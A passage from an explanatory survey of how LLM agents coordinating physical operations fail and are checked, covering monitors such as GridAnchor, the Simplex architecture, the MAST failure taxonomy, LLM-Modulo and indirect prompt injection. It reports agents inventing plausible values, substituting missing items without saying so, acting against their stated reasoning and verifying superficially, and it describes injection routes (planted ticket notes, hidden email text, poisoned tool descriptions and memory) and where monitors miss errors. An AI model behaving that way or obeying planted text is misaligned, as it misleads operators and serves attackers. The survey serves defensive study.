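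With 96 runs a day, a 95% limit would also produce about five false alarms daily. A limit of 13.8, which normal errors exceed once in a thousand runs, reduces this to about one every ten days but lets larger faults go undetected. Drift is harder to detect. When the other two thermometers agree exactly, the third must be about 0.9 °C off before $J$ reaches even the lower limit, which takes nine months at 0.1 °C a month. If all three drift together, perhaps because they came from the same batch, the residuals don't change.

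### Correct measurements, wrong statements

Power engineers use the same test to find bad meter data. The test compares measurements with one another, so it can miss an agent that receives correct measurements and then misstates them. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) calls such a misstatement a cyber-physical hallucination and describes a monitor built to catch it.

The study simulated a rural electricity network with 97 monitored connection points, called buses. Voltage at each bus must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Every 15 minutes, three small trained models act in sequence. A forecaster predicts demand and renewable output, an estimator estimates the voltage at each bus, and a dispatcher sets the batteries and decides how much renewable generation to switch off. The dispatcher is a language model with only 830,000 parameters. It also predicts the highest voltage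 that its action will produce.

The researchers injected eight kinds of wrong statement, including invented values, unit mistakes, swapped buses, outdated messages and slow drift. In the worst case, a unit or scale mistake by the dispatcher pushed seven buses above the limit, with a peak of 1.067, although every measurement was correct and no agent reported an error. Errors by the forecaster and the estimator spread to the dispatcher's messages, but only 3 of 257 such episodes led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions started with the dispatcher.

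GridAnchor checks the three messages in five steps:

1. It uses a simplified model of the network to calculate residuals between the agents' statements, the measurements and the physics. For example, the power measured at the substation should equal the stated demand minus the stated local generation, plus losses.
2. A neural network converts the residuals into a suspicion score for each statement.
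3. It compares each score with $n$ scores from correct statements of the same kind, recorded earlier. If $k$ of those are at least as high, the statement gets a p-value of $(1+k)/(n+1)$. With 999 earlier scores, 4 of them as high or higher, the p-value is 0.005.
4. It sorts the $m$ p-values for that time step and finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $0.1\,i/m$. It flags the $i$ statements with the smallest p-values.
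5. It replaces flagged forecasts with the last verified values, runs the estimator again, substitutes its own corrections for any voltages it still flags, and queries the dispatcher again. If it still flags the dispatcher's message, it makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted voltages inside the band, with a safety margin.

In the table, a bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step. All the runs cover the same 16 simulated days.

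| Protection | Bus-steps outside the voltage band | Hallucinated actions carried out per run | Renewable energy switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Classical residual test with GridAnchor's repair steps | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Safety filter on every action, no detection | 0% | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Expert controller that knows the true state | 0% | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

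The classical test does well here because the researchers gave it the forecaster's and estimator's statements as extra measurements. The same calculation can therefore help catch a misstatement, as long as the statement is one of its inputs. No difference between GridAnchor and the simpler detectors was statistically significant over 16 days, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the repair steps they shared.

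As a detector, GridAnchor scored 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.04. The classical test scored 0.576, and the best of the six baseline detectors scored 0.837. A seventh detector, which compares each message with repeated answers from copies of the agents and is given the size of error that counts as wrong, scored 0.874. GridAnchor was better on voltages and actions, which physics constrains tightly, and worse on forecasts.

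The statistical guarantee limits false alarms. A correct statement gets a p-value of 5% or less at most 5% of the time, provided that its score and the earlier scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This held on steps without an injected error, where the measured rate was 5.07%. On steps with one, the rate rose to 16.74% for the correct statements, because one wrong voltage also enlarges the residuals of its neighbours. The fourth step should keep the average share of false flags to 10%, but it was 46.8% during injected episodes, which is when an operator needs to know which agent to distrust.

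A second guarantee is that repaired actions keep voltages inside the band at least 95% of the time, provided the repair's prediction errors are exchangeable with those in earlier runs. The margin for these errors was large enough at 95.6% of repaired steps overall, but at only 84.0% when the forecaster or estimator made errors. An earlier margin, which Bahi and Masrur computed from clean voltage estimates, was large enough at only 33.2% of repaired steps in the calibration runs.

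GridAnchor detected outdated messages poorly, because an old message can be consistent with itself and with the physics. It also detected slow drift poorly, and flagged only 26.9% of the demand errors that the forecaster made without any injection. In the cold store, an hour-old set of readings would likewise pass a residual test, but checking the timestamps would reveal that it was old. The experiments were all simulations, and a large general-purpose model may make different mistakes from a tiny one trained for a single task.

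### Faults in a simulated robot arm

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) used a simulated robot arm to separate the LLM's failures from those that would occur with any planner. The arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. Llama-3, an open-weight model from 2024, planned 75 attempts, and a conventional script planned 75 more with the same starting positions and faults.

| Fault | Script succeeded | LLM succeeded |
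| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delayed position data | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Delay and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Joy concludes that physical faults affect both planners equally, since each succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts, and that the overall gap comes entirely from the corrupted plans. The results only partly support this. The scripted planner never wrote its plan as text, so plan corruption could not affect it. It also read the block's true position directly, so the delay did not affect it either. The delay was also mild, because the simulation had stored only half a second of history. The block settled by 2.5 cm in that time, which the open gripper could tolerate.

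The experiment's design also largely explains why the planners had equal results when the grip slipped. Each planner wrote one plan and carried it out without observing the scene again, and the simulator made the grip slip in the same attempts for both. A planner that checked whether it still held the block might have recovered.

The planners behaved differently even where neither succeeded. When the target was unreachable, the safety monitor recorded incidents for the LLM at all three fault strengths, but for the script only at the highest. At medium strength, the block ended 0.32 m from the target with the LLM and 0.22 m with the script.

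As a useful safeguard, code checked each plan's format and returned an empty plan when a corrupted one failed the check, so the arm did not move. Stopping is safe for an arm at a table, but a cold store with a failed cooling unit keeps warming while its coordinator does nothing.

### Checks between the plan and the plant

Format checks can catch a damaged instruction, but they miss dangerous instructions that are correctly formatted. In a chemical plant, developers can test an instruction on a simulation before sending it to the equipment. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for *fault-tolerant control*, which means keeping a process running safely after part of it has failed.

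Conventional code monitors the plant and identifies the fault. One LLM then chooses a recovery path from a formal map of the plant's operating states, and another proposes commands for pumps and valves or new target values for the existing controllers. A simulation of the plant, called a "digital twin", tests the proposal. Fixed rules check the simulated result against safety interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery. If the proposal fails, the LLM receives the specific reason and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, an engineered safety system takes over.

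The team tested two small older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on two simulated plants. The first plant moves liquid between four tanks. Across five faults with ten runs each, GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The paper's totals give 60 runs per model, which does not match its results for the individual faults.) GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but it also used some that it should not have. These made up 71 of its 184 activations when the main pump was degraded.

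The second plant is a chemical reactor with three conventional control loops. In one scenario, deposits on the cooling surface reduce heat transfer, so the cooling valve opens towards its limit while the reactor continues to heat up. Asking for a lower temperature no longer helps. The successful proposal reduced the inflow, which reduced the heat from the reaction but also lowered production. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 reactor runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. A run in which the safety system took over counted as a failure of the LLM, even if the plant stayed safe.

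Feedback helped the models correct slips but not persistent misunderstandings. When the cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found a safe setting in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs and failed in every run that needed a correction.

These tests make the task easier because the monitoring code gives the LLMs the correct fault. The simulation can test proposals only against faults that engineers have already modelled. If a drifting thermometer gave both the LLM and the simulation a false starting temperature, the proposal could pass every check and still be wrong for the real plant. Each decision took two to four seconds and a full run took 30 to 55 seconds, which is fast enough for slow processes but not for those that need a response within milliseconds.

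A companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes symbolic checks from simulation. A symbolic check tests whether the named valve exists and whether the plant's rules permit the next state. It takes almost no time, so the LLM can have many attempts. A simulation takes longer but can reveal that a permitted target is physically unreachable. For slow actions, the team recommends comparing the real plant with the simulated path throughout.

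### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, monitors the plant's state. It therefore handles cases that a check before an action misses, such as when the plant later behaves differently from the simulation or the LLM sends nothing. Simplex predates LLMs and was meant for any controller too complex to verify.

The complex controller normally runs the plant. A second, much simpler controller stands by, with behaviour that engineers can verify in advance. Between them is a decision rule based on the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. For a plant with linear dynamics and state $x$, engineers can describe such a region as

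$$\{x : x^\top P x \le 1\}.$$

They choose the matrix $P$ so that every state inside the region is within the safety limits and $x^\top P x$ falls whenever the simple controller is running. If the complex controller's next command could take the plant outside the region, the simple controller takes over.

The cold store could have a backup cooling unit with its own thermostat. Suppose that after a breakdown the room warms by at most 0.02 °C a minute, and the backup needs 30 minutes to stop the rise. The room can then gain 0.6 °C after the switch. If the decision rule runs only every 15 minutes, it can gain another 0.3 °C before the switch. Allowing a further 0.6 °C for thermometer error, the backup must start at

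$$8 - 0.6 - 0.3 - 0.6 = 6.5\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The backup still works if the coordinator misreads a ticket or calls the wrong engineer, as long as the coordinator can't switch it off. But the calculation of when to start the backup depends on the thermometers and the assumed rate of warming. If all the thermometers have drifted and read 1 °C too low, the backup starts too late.

Wide margins also have a drawback. In the power-grid experiment, the safety filter without error detection switched off far more renewable energy than GridAnchor did. A simple controller helps only where a simple safe action exists. A thermostat can cool a room, but it can't arrange storage for 1,200 doses at another hospital.

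### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Security agencies use the term *operational technology* for the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise against relying on LLMs for safety decisions.

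The fault-tolerant control designs are consistent with this advice, since the LLM only makes proposals and conventional safety systems remain in place. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues adds that operators should record every proposal, the information it was based on, the result of the check and the outcome. They should also keep the model version fixed between updates and replay recorded faults after each one. The boundary between office IT and plant control also needs to be explicit, because an LLM that reads plant documents gives attackers a new way in.

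### The Orchestrator Prize Challenge

The US military is trying to add a language interface to equipment that moves, carries weapons and often loses contact. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened a prize challenge worth up to \$100 million. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles, whatever their make. The organisers planned increasingly difficult sprints and would drop any company that failed one.

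According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, an earlier programme to buy thousands of drones quickly had missed its delivery goal, and commanders could not spare one soldier per drone. Earlier naval trials had used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected contractors. OpenAI's technology would reportedly only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder reported that some defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

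This limit removes some risks, but the model can still mistranslate a command. If a commander says "stay north of the river" and the model puts the boundary on the wrong side, the drones receive a valid instruction and no error message. As in the grid experiment, a check would have to compare the instruction with something independent of the model, such as a map on which the commander confirms the boundary.

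DroneDJ (2026) points out that radio interference and limited bandwidth force each drone to carry its own computing power and act partly independently. A coordinator's information about the fleet will therefore often be out of date, and a correction may not arrive in time.

Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company left the contest on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The challenge had no published results by 19 November, when the department said it would release them at completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

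## Wrong plans and wrong tool calls

A coordinator can fail even when all its data are correct, so better sensors or databases cannot prevent every failure. For example, every thermometer in the cold store may be accurate and every record current, but the coordinator may still book the van for 09:00, by which time the room will be above 8 °C.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) compared 27 papers on the limits of LLM agents and counted more than sixty named categories of error, many of which overlap.

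### Errors in the plan

A coordinator *drops a constraint* when its plan violates a condition in its instructions. For example, it might send the vaccine to the nearest hospital with free space when the instructions name the district hospital. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, agents lose track of conditions while they pursue a sub-goal, and this happens more often as the number of conditions grows. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day itineraries with many constraints, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Some of that gap is expected, because a planner that meets each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time meets all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

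A plan can also have sensible steps in the *wrong order*. This happens when the model assumes something that an earlier step should have established. Suppose the coordinator marks batch B-204 as "awaiting transfer" before it books the van, and the courier then has no van available. The stock database now contains a false record, and the next run may find it and leave the batch where it is.

A coordinator can take the *right action on the wrong object*. For example, it could book a van for batch B-240, which is at another clinic, and the courier's system would accept the request. This mistake is easy to make when identifiers differ by only a digit or two, or when the right object is missing. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found that models sometimes replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative instead of reporting its absence.

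Roig read 900 trajectories by hand, 30 for each combination of three models and ten tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases. The models substituted other items for missing ones and acted before checking the facts, for instance by guessing how a database was organised. Irrelevant tables and files led them to wrong conclusions. Under heavier loads, they wrote malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops.

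Size did not explain which models were reliable. Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) was only marginally better than Granite 4 Small (32 billion) on some tasks. DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three, scored 92.2% on the full benchmark and also beat DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture. Roig credits V3.1's extra reinforcement learning. All three models ran without extended reasoning, so reasoning models may make these mistakes less often than the study found.

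### Errors in the tool call

A model with a good plan still has to turn each step into a call with the right function name and arguments. ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise, lists seven types of error: too few calls, redundant calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value.

A *wrong argument* usually causes a visible error if its type is wrong. In the agent framework CrewAI, for example, a managing agent passed a structured object to a tool that expected plain text, and validation failed. But a wrong value of the right type passes validation. Models often produce such values when the user's request leaves out something the tool requires. In tests, they tended to make up a plausible value rather than ask for the missing one. If the courier's form required a shipment weight that the user hadn't given,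 the coordinator might enter 40 kg.

The model may also call an *invented tool*, sometimes with a name that appears elsewhere in its prompt. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the AutoGen framework where the system tried to call other agents' names as functions. The developer's set-up lacked the entries that link function names to code. A harness can easily reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, so this error is less dangerous than a valid call with a wrong value.

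Leading models now do well on single tool calls on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, but their performance drops when they have to keep track of earlier turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. In tasks with several functions, models using special output modes for tool calls made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times when they wrote their calls as ordinary text.

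### Errors in repeating, stopping and following through

A *repeated step* is mostly harmless if it only reads something, such as a thermometer, because the extra call uses only a few tokens. Opening a ticket twice is worse because two engineers may be sent. An agent may repeat a step because its context no longer contains the first call, or because the prompt already contains several similar calls and the model continues the pattern.

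The basic loop ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call, so the model can *stop too early* by writing its report before the work is done. In the cold store, it might book the van and report to the pharmacist without updating the stock database.

The opposite error is never stopping. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) gives the example of a maths problem that lacked the necessary numbers. One agent correctly replied that it could not solve the problem, but a second agent kept repeating the same request to continue. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in production systems, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

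Finally, an agent's *reasoning may not match its action*. The model generates both the reasoning and the tool call as text, and the harness does not check that the call follows from the reasoning. Cemri and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to investigate a bug in a code-checking program. It identified the cause and wrote a fix in its reasoning, but told the planning agent only where the relevant code was.

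### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues organised errors like these into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Six experts first read about 150 trajectories from five agent frameworks and noted what went wrong, without a prepared list of categories. The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines. Then, in each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five trajectories, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

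The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.88, but on a small sample and just after settling their differences together, so new annotators would probably agree less. In a further round on two frameworks that had not been used to develop the definitions, kappa was still 0.79.

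OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks. In a test, its labels matched human labels 94% of the time, but the kappa of 0.77 implies that about 74% would have matched by chance. It missed 23% of the failures that humans had marked, and 17% of the failures it marked were not in the human labels.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
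| System design (44%) | Repeats a step | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Reasoning does not match action | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
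| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

Repeated steps, mismatched actions and not recognising when to stop make up 41% of recorded failures. The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of failures rather than of runs, and one run can contain several failures. Other papers often quote 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups, but those figures come from an earlier and much smaller set of trajectories.

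The ranking depends heavily on the sample. Three frameworks (AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev) supplied 83% of the trajectories, mostly from maths problems and small programming tasks. The models were old, mainly GPT-4o and others of its time, and 200 of the runs used CodeLlama 7B, a small and much weaker model. A coordinator in a clinic or a data centre could easily produce a different ranking.

### Symptoms and causes

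A MAST label describes observable behavior in a trajectory, and the same behavior can have several causes. If an agent lacks a fact it needs, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the harness may have dropped it from the context. Cemri and colleagues warn about this ambiguity. Some failure modes with similar symptoms also often occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, so an automatic annotator can confuse them.

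Problem reports from developers show that ordinary code can cause what looks like a model error. In one case from Rehman and colleagues, the system stored only the first user message and kept reusing it, which led to wrong answers. In the trajectory, the model would appear to ignore its user. In another case, a component meant to run several agents in sequence started only the first. A reader might label that run "stops too early", although the model may not have decided to stop.

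Rehman and colleagues began with 22,848 closed reports from 21 open-source projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Coordination and execution problems were the largest category at 22.0%, while memory and state problems made up 14.7% and tool problems 9.2%. The team identified causes for 57.2% of the reports. Workflow problems, such as lost context or missing stop conditions, accounted for 29.4% of these causes, tool integration for 11.7% and memory for 11.1%. Developers report problems that they notice and expect the project to fix, so these figures are a poor measure of how often a model chooses a bad plan.

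Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST, and some of their data support this. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 runs in the ChatDev framework, but in 3 of 100 in MetaGPT. Both frameworks simulate a software company and received the same programming tasks, so the difference must come largely from their design.

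The team also changed ChatDev while keeping the model the same. Clearer roles raised success on a set of 32 tasks from 25.0% (8 tasks) to 34.4% (11 tasks). A redesigned process, in which work continued until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, raised success to 40.6% (13 tasks). These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

Design can't compensate for all of a model's weaknesses, however. CodeLlama 7B failed to recognise when to stop in 97 of 100 ChatDev runs and still failed in 76 of 100 MetaGPT runs. A newer taxonomy, *TRACE*, therefore links each type of failure to the skills that the agent lacked. It draws on about 10,000 trajectories from seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, and separates failures in planning and acting from failures in monitoring progress and evaluating the outcome.

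### Failures in IT operations

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to work much closer to a coordinator's. They labelled 310 trajectories from ITBench, a benchmark of IT-operations tasks. In these trajectories, an agent investigated outages by querying logs and measurements to find the cause of faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The agent used the same Codex-based harness with three different models.

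The study's success measure is mean recall, the average share of the expected answers that appeared in the agent's list of up to five. A recall of 75% therefore doesn't mean the agent fully solved 75% of the incidents.

| Model | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Runs with lost history | Reasoning did not match action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% | 31% |
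| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% | 92% of failed runs |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% | 94% |

Recall differed by a factor of six between models using the same harness, so the choice of model matters here. The weaker models had more failure modes, which Sebin and colleagues interpret as a cascade in which a small early mismatch leads to further errors. This is plausible, but a count of failure modes does not show which came first or whether one caused another.

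The team compared failed runs with successful ones to find out which failure modes are harmful. Repeating steps was mostly harmless and occurred in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An engineer would also query the same measurement several times to see whether a service had stabilised. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, perhaps because it stopped checking too soon. Agents also often broke rules about format or sequence but still found the correct cause.

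The modes most closely tied to failure were not recognising when to stop, stopping too early, losing the conversation history, drifting from the task and failing to ask for clarification. Kimi-K2 drifted from the task in about a quarter of its failed runs. When a tool call returned a minor error, it often stopped investigating the outage and began debugging its own investigation scripts.

The study lists two other modes as both fatal and recoverable. One is incorrect verification, which it names as the strongest predictor of failure and reports was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. The other is a mismatch between reasoning and action. The two labels contradict each other unless "fatal" only means more frequent in failed runs, since such a mode can still occur in many successful runs. The comparison also cannot prove that a mode caused a failure,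 because a difficult incident may lead to a longer run, more lost history and a wrong answer.

For Gemini-3-Flash, the team recommends that the harness require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before accepting that an incident is over. For Kimi-K2, which had trouble with stopping, they recommend moving the stop conditions into ordinary code.

### LLM-Modulo

Checks of this kind can also come before the first action. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, an arrangement in which the LLM suggests plans and external checkers decide whether to accept them. They argued that LLMs are good at producing plausible candidates but can't reliably plan or verify plans on their own. The arrangement is a loop:

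1. The LLM writes a candidate plan.
2. Each checker tests the plan against explicit requirements, for example on timing, cost or the order of steps.
3. If a checker rejects the plan, the harness adds the reason to the prompt and the LLM tries again.
4. The harness releases the plan once every mandatory checker accepts it, or gives up after a set number of attempts.

In the cold store, the LLM might propose a pick-up at 07:30. A checker calculates from the rate of warming that the room will reach 8 °C at 07:10, so it rejects the plan and returns that time to the LLM as the reason. The LLM then proposes 06:45. The fault-tolerant controllers of Vyas and colleagues work similarly, and one of their checkers is a simulation of the plant.

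If the checkers are correct, an accepted plan meets every requirement they encode, however unreliable the LLM is. The checkers cannot enforce a requirement that nobody encoded, and they can accept a bad plan if their data are wrong.

A checker can also raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. If each proposal independently has probability $q$ of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in $k$ attempts is

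$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat a misunderstanding, but the reasons an attempt was rejected can help it do better than blind guessing. Without a reliable checker, extra attempts are much less useful. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten agents in which sampling more attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded.

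For a small problem whose requirements can all be stated formally, it is often better to use a conventional planning program and leave out the LLM. But a conventional planner needs a complete model of the available actions and their effects, whereas a checker can test a single requirement. The LLM can also propose steps based on a ticket note or an email that no formal model covers.

Newer models have weakened the claim that LLMs can't plan. On TravelPlanner, the share of valid plans rose from 0.6% with GPT-4 to about 10% with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024. The best configuration with external verifiers reached about 65%. The verifiers contributed far more than the better model did, but the comparison includes no models released after 2024, so it doesn't show how much verifiers help today. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the best reported success rate rose from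 about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. Gemini-3-Flash's results on ITBench also show that a model can do well on many investigations without a formal plan verifier.

The case for a separate check has held up better, because models still often approve wrong results. Incorrect verification was Gemini-3-Flash's main weakness in the ITBench study. In the MAST trajectories, Cemri and colleagues found that many verifying agents made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. Code is therefore a better check than a second LLM when the requirement can be written as code. A few lines can confirm that a van is refrigerated and will arrive before 07:10. No formal checker can determine whether an engineer stuck behind a closed bridge will really come after lunch, so that remains a matter of judgement.

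## Instructions and false data planted by attackers

A coordinator can use a ticket note about a closed bridge because the model can read ordinary language and act on it. Attackers can exploit the same ability. If somebody adds a note saying that the district hospital is full and that all vaccine must go to a different address, the coordinator may send the van there, although the pharmacist never asked for the change.

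In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places an instruction in content that an agent will read while working on somebody else's task. Conventional programs mostly keep commands apart from data. The courier's booking form, for example, stores whatever a customer types into the address field and doesn't run it. A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one stream of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers train models to give tool results less authority, but this is a learned tendency that the harness doesn't enforce.

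Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

### Entry points and reach

In the cold store, three systems return text that outsiders can influence. Suppliers name the batches in the stock database, contractors write ticket notes, and the courier writes its own confirmations. Four tools change something: `update_batch`, `open_ticket`, `book_courier` and `cancel_booking`. Text planted in any of the three systems could trigger any of the four tools, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. In eight of these, text in one system triggers an action in another. If the clinic also connects a mailbox, with one tool for reading email and one for sending it, the number rises to 4 × 5 =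 20. Many combinations are useless to an attacker, but the total is the number of text sources multiplied by the number of tools that change something, so each new system like the mailbox adds more combinations than the last.

The attacker can also use the coordinator's permissions. A contractor who is only allowed to write ticket notes could get a van booked by putting an instruction in a note, because the coordinator that reads the notes can book vans. Security engineers call a program that can be tricked in this way a confused deputy.

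The places where attackers can plant instructions or false data are easy to overlook. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, includes tickets, logs and runbooks (written procedures for operators) among these places, alongside documents and web pages. *INFUSE* (2026) criticises two earlier web-agent benchmarks for planting instructions only in web pages and omitting the files, configuration settings and terminal output that agents read in ordinary work.

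### Four routes into a coordinator

Retrieved text, such as the ticket note, is the most familiar route. The attacker only needs permission to write somewhere the coordinator will later read.

A second route is the *tool description*. The harness puts every tool's description into the prompt, usually before the task begins, so whoever writes one can influence all later choices. For example, a description could falsely state that the coordinator must consult the tool before booking any courier. The Model Context Protocol is designed to keep servers from seeing into one another, but their descriptions still end up in the same prompt. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) warns that a malicious tool may manipulate other tools as well as the agent's observations.

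*Poisoned memory* lasts longer, because many agents save notes for later runs and a planted statement can get into them. If the coordinator saves "the hospital's new address is ..." in its own words, the note will appear in the next run to be the coordinator's own, with no record that the contractor supplied the address. Every later run could load the false note, even long after somebody has deleted the original ticket.

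An attacker can mislead the coordinator with *falsified measurements*, which contain no instructions. For example, someone who keeps two of the thermometers cold can prevent the coordinator from ever ordering a repair, even though every reading it receives is genuine. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes related attacks on robots, in which the attacker rearranges objects or alters surfaces to deceive the robot's perception. Such attacks change the physical surroundings rather than the software, so they bypass digital defences and can keep working after a software update.

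### AgentDojo

AgentDojo was an early attempt to measure injection in agents that make many tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks. They paired these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 test cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. An LLM judge would have been a poor choice because the planted text might mislead it too.

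The main attack was a message claiming that the agent had to do something important before the user's task. It succeeded against GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names of the user and the model. A wrong guess at either name cut the rate to about 23%. In the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned, the rate was 92%. The attack never fully achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out personal data.

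More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction. A low attack success rate in this test can therefore reflect a model's inability to carry out the task rather than resistance to the attack.

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which shows whether an agent could achieve the goal at all.

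### Attack rates in 2026

Ready-made attacks now rarely work against the best-protected models. Gray Swan, a company that organises public attack competitions, selected 1,804 successful attacks in 37 scenarios for a benchmark built with the British and American government AI institutes and model developers. In the results that Anthropic published in September, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 tries was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. It was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. The comparison left out models that competition participants had targeted, so it measures resistance to attacks developed against other models.

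Attackers that adapt their attacks succeed far more often. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, which refines its attacks on 40 coding scenarios and then makes 200 attempts at each. In 2026 the company trained a stronger version for longer on the same scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on. The *probes* are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

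| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success despite probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

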